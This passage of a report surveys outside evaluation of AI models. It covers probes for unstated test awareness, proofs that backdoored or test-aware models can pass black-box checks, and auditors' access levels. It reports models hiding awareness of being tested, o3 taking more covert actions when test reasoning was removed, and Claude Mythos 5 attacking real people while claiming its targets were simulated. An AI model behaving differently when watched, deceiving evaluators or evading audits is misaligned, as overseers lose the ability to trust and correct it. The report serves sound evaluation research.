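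Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a different version of the measure. For each turn in its automated audits, the company had the NLA's verbaliser describe one activation, at the punctuation just before the model's response. It excluded scenarios that openly mentioned testing. Of the remaining turns, 83.0% showed no awareness of being tested, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness that was stated, internal or both. In most of that 7.6%, the awareness was unstated. In a control set of about 2,700 turns from the company's own coding sessions, seven turns (0.3%) showed internal awareness, and the model never stated it.

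These figures depend heavily on whether the unit is a conversation or a full investigation. Unstated awareness appeared in about 29% of separate conversations, while most full investigations contained some internal awareness, though later discussions of the test itself may have raised the second figure. The Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 results therefore can't show which model was more aware. Anthropic also built a probe from prompts that did or didn't call the situation a test, but its scores correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's descriptions.

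There is some evidence that the internal signal affects behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed directions related to evaluation awareness in an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the model stated its awareness less often and cooperated somewhat more with harmful requests. Suppression had limited effects on deception and self-preservation. Unstated awareness has also persisted in later models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model doesn't always put into words.

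### Probes compared with direct questions

Another outside method is to ask the model whether a given text comes from a test. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) compared this method with a probe on 11 models, using the same 400 items for both. Half the items described evaluation and half described deployment, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The probe was a direction computed from 203 other pairs of prompts.

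Manek reports the probe's AUROC and the accuracy of the model's answers, and finds that the probe's numbers are usually higher. But the two scales aren't equivalent. If the probe's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, the best accuracy it can reach on equally large groups is

best accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An AUROC of 0.75 then corresponds to an accuracy of about 68%. The third column applies this conversion to Manek's results.

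| Model | Probe AUROC | Approximate best accuracy of the probe | Accuracy when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 65% | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 72% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 72% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 64% | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 69% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 67% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 69% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 61% | 61.0% |
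| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 56% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 79% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 64% | 51.5% |

The probe still performs better for nine of the models, often by a wide margin. The two methods are about equal for Gemma 2 9B. For Gemma 2 2B, the direct question is clearly better, although its accuracy of 77.0% looks almost the same as the probe's AUROC of 0.756.

Even this comparison favors the probe. Manek reports the best layer for each model, chosen on the same items used to score it. With 400 items, a useless probe's AUROC would vary by about 0.03 by chance, so the best of several dozen layers could easily exceed 0.55. Gemma 2 27B's 0.586 is therefore unimpressive. The conversion also assumes that someone has picked the best threshold and knows which end of the scale means "test". Manek warns that the sign of the score has no fixed meaning, because the study computed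 the direction from answer tokens and then applied it to whole prompts. The direct-question results have a limitation too, since Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy covers only the 60% of questions to which it gave a usable answer. All 11 models are also small and old by current standards.

Manek's items have correct labels, but the labels describe the texts, and a model can recognise a description of a test without believing that it is being tested itself. No one can check what Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview believed during an audit, so there is no true rate to compare with the stated or internal figures. A model may not state a suspicion, and an NLA may add an inference that the model didn't make. Asking the model afterwards doesn't reliably show what it believed, since the question can prompt it to notice clues it had missed, and the answer may not be honest.

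Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their internal measure of evaluation awareness changes when the model's belief that it is being tested should change. They rewrote prompts to be more realistic, for instance by turning an exam question about a chemical compound into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Across 11 evaluations, the measure fell or stayed the same, though several of the changes were small enough to be noise. Steering Opus 4.6 towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the measure in the expected direction on all six evaluations tested. These results support using the measure to compare two versions of a test on the same model, but they don't show that a reading of 20% means the model suspected a test 20% of the time.

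## Theoretical limits of querying and of inspecting weights

A tool that fails in a comparison like these might succeed with a better auditor or more time. But proofs can show what no tool of a given kind could do, as long as their assumptions hold. The most basic limit on querying is that many different models can pass the same finite set of tests.

### Two models that pass the same tests

Suppose model A always writes safe code. Model B gives the same answers as A unless the prompt contains a certain trigger, in which case it inserts a security flaw. If none of the test prompts contains the trigger, the two models get the same results. Testing every prompt would distinguish them, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens.

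If a fraction p of prompts contain the trigger and the evaluator draws n prompts at random, then

chance of never hitting the trigger = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of prompts with the trigger | 1,000 queries | 3,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | 5.0% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | 74.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |

Hitting the trigger is also not enough if the evaluator overlooks the flaw in the code.

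The share of prompts with the trigger may be much higher in use than in testing. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that hardly ever met snow in its tests and now belongs to someone in a snowy region. Let ε be the share of test prompts with the trigger, δ the share in use, and L the extra harm per triggered prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. However the evaluator analyses the results of n random tests, the expected error in the estimate of average harm, for at least one of the two models, is at least

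(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 1/10,000, δ = 1/10, L = 1 and 1,000 tests, this is about 0.023. The error is substantial relative to the true difference in harm between A and B, which is 0.1.

Evaluators can also choose each prompt in the light of earlier answers. This doesn't help in the worst case, where the triggers are scattered as if at random and every new prompt has the same chance ε of being one. But a trigger of that kind is, on average, just as rare in use as in testing. To make it rare in tests and common in use, someone needs a secret that produces triggers on demand. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Srivastava proves that every prompt in use could then be a trigger while no efficient evaluator with black-box access could tell the unsafe model from a safe one. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

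### When a model can recognise a test

A model might also use signs of testing itself as its trigger. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about this case with three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes only a finite set of interactions.
2. A model's behaviour can depend on clues about whether a test is under way.
3. At least two candidate models behave identically in all the observed interactions and differently in others.

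Therefore, no test limited to those interactions can tell the two candidates apart, even if only one is aligned with its developer's intentions. This conclusion does little more than restate the third assumption, so the theorem matters only if such pairs of models exist.

To show that they can, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B to output the label "refuse" when the system prompt announced an evaluation and "comply" when it announced deployment. With those system prompts, the model chose the right label for every new user prompt. With reworded system prompts, however, it gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two thirds of them. Santos-Grueiro treats this as further evidence that test results are fragile. The result also suggests that an evaluator who varied the wording would soon have noticed something odd about this model.

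The theorem loses much of its force if the model can't predict which prompts are tests. Let V be the largest difference between tests and ordinary use in the probability of any kind of response. Let I be the mutual information, which measures how much the model's input reveals about whether it is in a test. If tests and ordinary use are equally common,

V ≤ √(2I)

If the best possible guess about whether an input is a test is right 55% of the time, both in tests and in ordinary use, I is about 0.005 (in natural-log units) and V is at most about 0.10. A model that never misbehaved in tests could then misbehave in at most about 10% of ordinary cases. If the input reveals nothing about the setting, the model must misbehave at the same rate in both.

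An evaluator may only need to put an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves, which doesn't require identifying the model exactly. If n random prompts from real use produce no misbehaviour, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 3,000 clean results put it below 1 in 1,000. This holds even for a deceptive model, if it can't tell which prompts the evaluator is checking. However, a service with a million conversations a day could still have nearly 1,000 bad ones daily, and the limit offers no protection against an attacker who knows what triggers the misbehaviour and uses it deliberately.

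### False explanations from a remote service

Asking for reasons doesn't solve the problem if the provider is dishonest. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares such a provider to a club bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason.

Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a user can't detect from a single request that a decision has been explained using a different model from the one that made it. Suppose a bank's model secretly refuses loans to everyone over 60, and a 62-year-old who earns £30,000 applies. After the refusal, the bank's software could construct a second model that ignores age but refuses anyone who earns less than £35,000, and give the applicant that model's reason. The explanation fits both the applicant's income and the refusal, so nothing looks wrong. Substitute models are easy to find, because exactly half of all possible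 yes-or-no models that ignore age give the required answer for any one applicant.

Comparing several explanations can expose a model's reliance on a hidden feature. If a loan refusal is explained by an income rule, but the model approves a 45-year-old who differs from the refused applicant only in age, the income rule can't be the real one. Every model that relies on a hidden feature produces at least one contradictory pair like this, but finding one can take many attempts.

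Le Merrer and Trédan estimated how many pairs of requests a user would need by training 30 small neural networks on German credit records and swapping sensitive details between applicants. Swapping employment, age, foreign status, and sex and marital status together changed 4.25% of decisions, while swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. They report that a user would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to find at least one changed decision with 99% confidence. Those numbers correspond to 99.9% confidence, because the chance of finding no change in n pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of decisions that change. Reaching 99% takes about 107 and 1,704 pairs. A provider could also block users who send so many requests.

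A single pair of contradictory answers is weaker evidence when it comes from a language model, because random sampling can produce different answers to identical requests. The evaluator has to repeat each request and compare how often each answer appears.

A provider can still fool an auditor who computes an attribution instead of asking for an explanation. LIME and SHAP rely on edited inputs, which often look unlike real ones. Researchers have shown that a provider can exploit this by using a biased model for inputs that look real and a harmless one for inputs that look edited, so that the scores describe the harmless model.

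### Evidence that test awareness changes behaviour

That trick works only if the system can recognise a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all speculated during evaluations that they might be in a test. Such remarks alone don't show that a model behaved differently as a result.

An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI on an older model, o3, gives more direct evidence. They edited the model's written reasoning and measured how often it took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information. Apollo Research reports that the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. Editing the reasoning might itself affect the model's behaviour, but that alone would be unlikely to move the rate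 in opposite directions. This is good evidence that test awareness made o3 behave better, at least in these scenarios.

Evidence of this kind is scarcer for newer models. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that a language model, judging from internal readouts, linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness affected behaviour, or whether it made the model act better or worse.

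A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others rely on) against real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

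The stated belief in a simulation may therefore have been an excuse for the attack rather than its cause. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An evaluator who discarded all such runs could easily miss the most serious warnings.

### Backdoors that the weights don't reveal

A language model's weights determine the probability of every answer to every possible prompt. An evaluator with white-box access therefore has the information that a finite set of test answers leaves out, but still has to extract it from the weights.

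Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that detecting a backdoor can be infeasible. They consider a customer who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key, which it can use to slightly alter any input and get the output it wants.

Their first theorem shows that, if secure digital signatures exist, the company can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that no efficient algorithm limited to queries can find an input on which the original and backdoored versions differ.

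Their second theorem covers white-box access to two simple kinds of model: those trained with a method called random Fourier features, and certain networks with one hidden layer. No efficient algorithm can distinguish a backdoored model of either kind from a clean one, even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, including problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

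If the second theorem's assumptions hold, no efficient method can be guaranteed to find every backdoor in every neural network from the weights. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, so it doesn't show that its way of hiding a backdoor would work in a language model.

A customer may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the customer supply the random numbers for training, so that the company can't tamper with them, and adding noise to each input, so that small alterations no longer trigger the backdoor. Adding noise is reliable only if the customer knows how large the alterations can be. Further training may not help, since backdoors based on digital signatures can survive it.

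Most backdoors studied in language models come from poisoned training data, in which the attacker pairs triggers with bad responses. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this method can't give the attacker cryptographic protection if the rule that defines a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of training examples. If 5,000 labelled examples are enough to teach the model the rule, a defender with 5,000 similar examples can repeat the training and learn it too, so the attacker can't make the rule too hard for the defender without also making it too hard for the model. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted recovery.

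The theorem is of limited use to an auditor because the defender needs to know the training procedure and have many labelled examples of triggers, which an auditor who has never seen the backdoor activate won't have. It covers reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that one exists. It also excludes backdoors written directly into the weights or planted through the random numbers used in training.

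### Having the weights and interpreting them

A model's internals can be hard to interpret even without a cryptographic backdoor. A model with 8 billion weights performs billions of multiplications for each token, and a complete record of them wouldn't show which ones are involved in classifying a prompt as a likely test. Even when researchers find a circuit that reproduces a behaviour, other circuits may explain it equally well. Santos-Grueiro argues that internal evidence could distinguish two models that behave identically in tests if their activations differ, but doesn't claim that current tools can guarantee this.

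A probe shows how much depends on interpretation. If an evaluator runs one on a random sample of conversations from real use, Srivastava's correction for its mistakes gives

estimated share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of real cases caught − false-alarm rate)

If a probe catches 90% of real cases, wrongly flags 5% of other conversations and flags 7% of conversations overall, the estimated share of real cases is (7% − 5%)/(90% − 5%), or about 2.4%. If the false-alarm rate is really 6%, the estimate falls to about 1.2%, and if it is 7%, to zero. Running the probe on more conversations reduces random error but can't correct a mistaken false-alarm rate. To measure that rate, the evaluator needs conversations in which the model's internal state is known. Models with planted behaviours can supply approximate examples.

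## The costs and safeguards of deeper access

Outside evaluators can't test a probe on a closed model unless its developer gives them some access to the activations. Charnock and colleagues group developers' reasons to hesitate under security and staff time. Both concerns depend heavily on what the evaluator receives.

### What each kind of access puts at risk

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rated these risks after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They wrote the paper for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They call a risk high if the access is a main route to the harm, medium if it makes the harm noticeably easier, and low if it contributes only indirectly. The table gives some of their ratings, with a dash where there is no rating.

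| What the evaluator gets | Theft of the model | Learning how to rebuild it | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, including logits | medium | low | – | high | low |
| Read access to weights and activations | high | medium | – | medium | high |
| Power to change weights and activations | medium | – | high | high | medium |
| Training data | – | high | medium | low | high |
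| Evaluation results | – | medium | low | medium | high |

Letting an evaluator query a released model adds little to the risks in the first row, because anyone who pays can already query it. The added risk is large only when the evaluator can query something the public can't, such as an unreleased model or a version without safety training.

The ratings rest largely on expert judgement, and few of the paper's real examples involve evaluators. The closest example is LLaMA, which Meta sent to approved outside researchers in 2023. The full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is good evidence against sending out model files, but weaker evidence against letting people work on a model that stays on the company's servers.

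Even so, an evaluator who can read enough activations can work out weights. Much of a model consists of tables of numbers that turn one vector into another, y = Wx. Suppose the evaluator records as many independent inputs as x has entries, and puts them side by side in a table X and the matching outputs in a table Y. Then

W = Y X⁻¹

If x has 8,192 entries, about 8,192 tokens of varied text are enough to recover that table, apart from rounding errors. Charnock and colleagues consider white-box access the riskiest kind because it makes this sort of reverse engineering easier.

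A company can limit the risk of its model being copied by capping how much data leaves its servers. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, and making an exact copy requires receiving roughly that much data. At 1 gigabyte a day, that would take more than two years. But a cap does not protect a trade secret that fits in one sentence, such as the proportions of different data in the training mix.

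Internal measurements also take storage and staff. In a model with 100 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers, saving every layer's activation takes about 1.6 megabytes per token, or 16 terabytes for 1,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens. Employees have to set up the access, supervise it and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues add that a long evaluation can delay a release, and that the model may change so much in the meantime that the results describe a different version.

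Interpreting internal readings also takes skill. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write reports on 60 passages from AI policy documents. In one condition it received notes on the text, and in another, readings from inside a second model that had processed the passage. Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. Reports written with the internal readings scored nearly the same on correctness as those written with notes (4.60, compared with 4.68), but much lower on tying claims to the passage (3.25, compared with 4.52).

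Yoo then supplied readings from the wrong passage without telling the auditor. The auditor cited almost as many pieces of evidence as before. In 39 of the 60 cases, the report was largely correct but seriously misused the irrelevant readings, and only three of those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. Citations of internal evidence can therefore make a report look better supported than it is. The result doesn't show that a skilled auditor of a model would do as badly, because the answers were in the passages and the task hardly called for internal evidence.

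### Access levels and assurance levels

Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it, and time as separate things to negotiate, because a company may give evaluators a lot of one and little of another. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had only a week. More of one can make up slightly for a lack of another. Access to log-probabilities reduces the number of samples an evaluator needs, which saves time. But a complete description of the training data won't make a backdoor easy to find through queries, and an evaluator with a week can't make much use of a thousand internal documents.

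The proposal then combines the three into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | outputs, chain of thought, versions without safety training or filters | fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, log-probabilities, sampling controls | activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective |
| Information | system prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, how the safeguards work | detailed testing methods, settings used in deployment | breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
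| Time | at least 20 business days | at least 20 business days | more than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | minor updates and low-risk models | large gains in ability | step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

Charnock and colleagues think leading companies could offer AL2 now. They describe AL3 as experimental, and in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The levels are convenient for contracts but less precise than the separate dimensions. For example, an evaluator who has access to every activation but only one week to work fits none of the levels.

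*Frontier AI Auditing* uses four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The levels cover the whole company as well as the model.

| Level | Length and access | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | weeks; black-box access, some internal documents | abilities that are hard to bring out, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
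| AAL-2 | months; grey-box access, logs, interviews across the company | secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | years; white-box access, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | unknown methods of evasion, compromised chips | several million dollars a year |

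An AAL-1 auditor could report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. An auditor would need to reach AAL-3 to say that the company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It calls its cost estimates very uncertain, and it considered AAL-4 infeasible at the time of publication.

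### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's Code of Practice calls for companies to share more with evaluators than they must disclose publicly. Apollo Research reads Appendix 3.4 as saying that "adequate access" for a company's in-house evaluators includes the chain of thought and, as appropriate, activations, gradients and logits. Charnock and colleagues say the same appendix also covers the system prompt, training data and past test results, as appropriate, and treats at least 20 business days as enough for most evaluations.

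Hurel and colleagues quote a commitment to give outsiders "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internal components and unmitigated versions where appropriate. Charnock and colleagues interpret Measure 3.5 as entitling outside evaluators who monitor a model after release to access the versions with the fewest safety mitigations and their chains of thought.

The words "as appropriate" could allow a company to deny outsiders access to activations. Charnock and colleagues conclude that black-box access, with the chain of thought and some information, is probably the minimum the Code allows, but they acknowledge that others may read it differently.

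### Apollo's case and the developers' case

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to raw reasoning, activations, fine-tuning and model versions with fewer safeguards. Its main reason is that a model may recognize that it is being evaluated without saying so, which an evaluator who reads only the model's text can't detect.

Apollo also asks for steerable endpoints. A company that has found a way to suppress its model's tendency to classify situations as tests would host a version with the suppression switched on and let outsiders query it. More generally, Apollo thinks outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it.

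The steerable endpoint is probably the easiest of these requests to grant, because the evaluator receives only text and learns little about the weights. But the evaluator has to trust that the company suppressed the right thing. A second endpoint, steered by the same amount in a random direction, would help the evaluator tell whether a change in behaviour came from suppressing the suspicion or just from disturbing the model.

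Apollo's argument for activations, that training can hide a signal there less easily than in outputs, is less secure. It may be true, but in AuditBench the white-box tools were least useful on the models trained most strictly not to confess. Apollo's business is testing models, so it also has an interest in the outcome, as the companies do.

Companies cite confidentiality as a reason to limit access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company's answer is to give a few evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. This is a reasonable way to address the risk of leaks, but everyone else has to rely on evaluators the company agreed to admit and on what it lets them publish.

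### Granting access without handing over the weights

With a remote interface, the evaluator writes code and the company runs it on the model. NDIF already works roughly this way for open-weight models. In principle, the evaluator can train probes, patch activations, compute gradients and fine-tune the model. If the interface returns finished results, such as a probe's AUROC, instead of raw activations, the evaluator can no longer do the calculation that recovers W.

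The evaluator must trust the company to run the code on the right model and return the true results. The company also sees the tests and could train later models to pass them. Each experiment takes about as much computing as it would in-house, so most of the extra work is building the interface and checking the outputs that leave it.

Evaluators can also study the model at a secure facility. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares this to the "clean rooms" that companies use in mergers, where a separate team studies confidential files. At the facility, evaluators can use the company's internal tools, read documents and question staff, which they could not do through an interface. The company has to trust them with what they remember afterwards. The paper also says that evaluation environments should stop the company from watching or influencing the tests. This is hard to guarantee on the company's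 own computers, so the evaluators have to trust the company's equipment. The work mainly takes skilled people's time, which depends more on the length of the visit than on the size of the model.

Hardware attestation relies less on the good behaviour of the company and the evaluator. It uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that encrypts the data it is working on and issues a signed statement of which program it is running. The company loads the weights, the evaluator loads the tests, and each sees only the output that both have agreed to. They can run any analysis they both approve, including one that reads activations. Both must trust the chip's maker and the approved program, and the evaluator needs some proof that the weights in the enclave are the ones the company deploys.

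The software group OpenMined has tested such a system with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on NVIDIA H100 chips, but only with small models that were not in production. An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with 800 gigabytes of weights needs at least ten. The system would have to protect all of those chips and the links between them, and the small trials are a poor basis for estimating what that would cost.

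Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a set of weights and then prove that those weights produced a given response. It uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that is quick to check and can keep the weights secret. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) reports 110 tokens a second on one H100 for the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times.

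At 80 times the computing needed for the response itself, few providers would prove everything. Proving a random 1% of responses would add about 80% to the bill. That could be enough, provided that the provider has to fix each response before it learns which ones users will check. If it secretly sends 5% of requests to a cheaper model, the chance that 100 random checks all miss the substitution is

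0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

The proof gives evaluators of closed models a trusted link between the model they tested and the model that answers users, which Gao and colleagues' test does not. However, it doesn't give them any activations to study. A provider can also commit to a dangerous model and correctly prove that this model answered.

### Using an open model as a stand-in

Researchers who lack internal access to a closed model often study an open one instead. Their findings carry over best when black-box access is enough to confirm them. For example, an evaluator can use gradients on Llama to find a prompt that defeats its safeguards, then send that prompt to a closed model. If it works there too, the evaluator has shown that the closed model has the same weakness, without having to assume that the two models are similar.

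Flaws in a measure also carry over fairly well from open models to closed ones. If sparse autoencoders get good label scores on an open model with random weights, a good label score on a closed model is also suspect.

Measured values transfer much less well between models. In Manek's study of evaluation awareness, the same kind of probe worked much better on some open models than on others. In the credit-scoring audit, stating an applicant's gender counted slightly against men with Llama 3.1 and slightly against women with a finance model from the Llama 3 family. If even related models can differ in the direction of a bias, an open model's score is a poor estimate of the score for an unrelated closed model.

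A finding of no faults is the result least likely to carry over from one model to another, because a fault can come from one company's training data. Studying Llama would not have revealed the badly translated training examples that probably made Claude Opus 4.6 answer English messages in Russian. A smaller model that the same company trained on the same data would make a better stand-in. The company could support using it by running the same measurements on both models and publishing how closely the results agree.

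### METR's work at Anthropic

METR's recent work at Anthropic is an example of deep access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks there between August and October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. That is roughly half a year of one person's work. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it got free use of Anthropic's models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team used company equipment and workspace.

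Inside access did not remove METR's uncertainty about how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR concluded that the pace on well-specified tasks was probably about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own capability index gave 1.9 times, while an analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4.

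Readers can check little of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help its rivals move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Without these disclosures, readers might assume the published evidence was complete. But outside experts still can't check METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, much of which METR says could plausibly be read in several ways.

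The access did reveal a gap between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence may well have been true, and someone scoring the document for an index would have had no reason to mark it down. But it understated the acceleration by leaving out how close the estimate was to 2.

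In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical in May, judging that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about risk. Anthropic widened METR's access after the May review, though it could have stopped inviting METR.

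From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, which will make outside scrutiny less dependent on developers' invitations.
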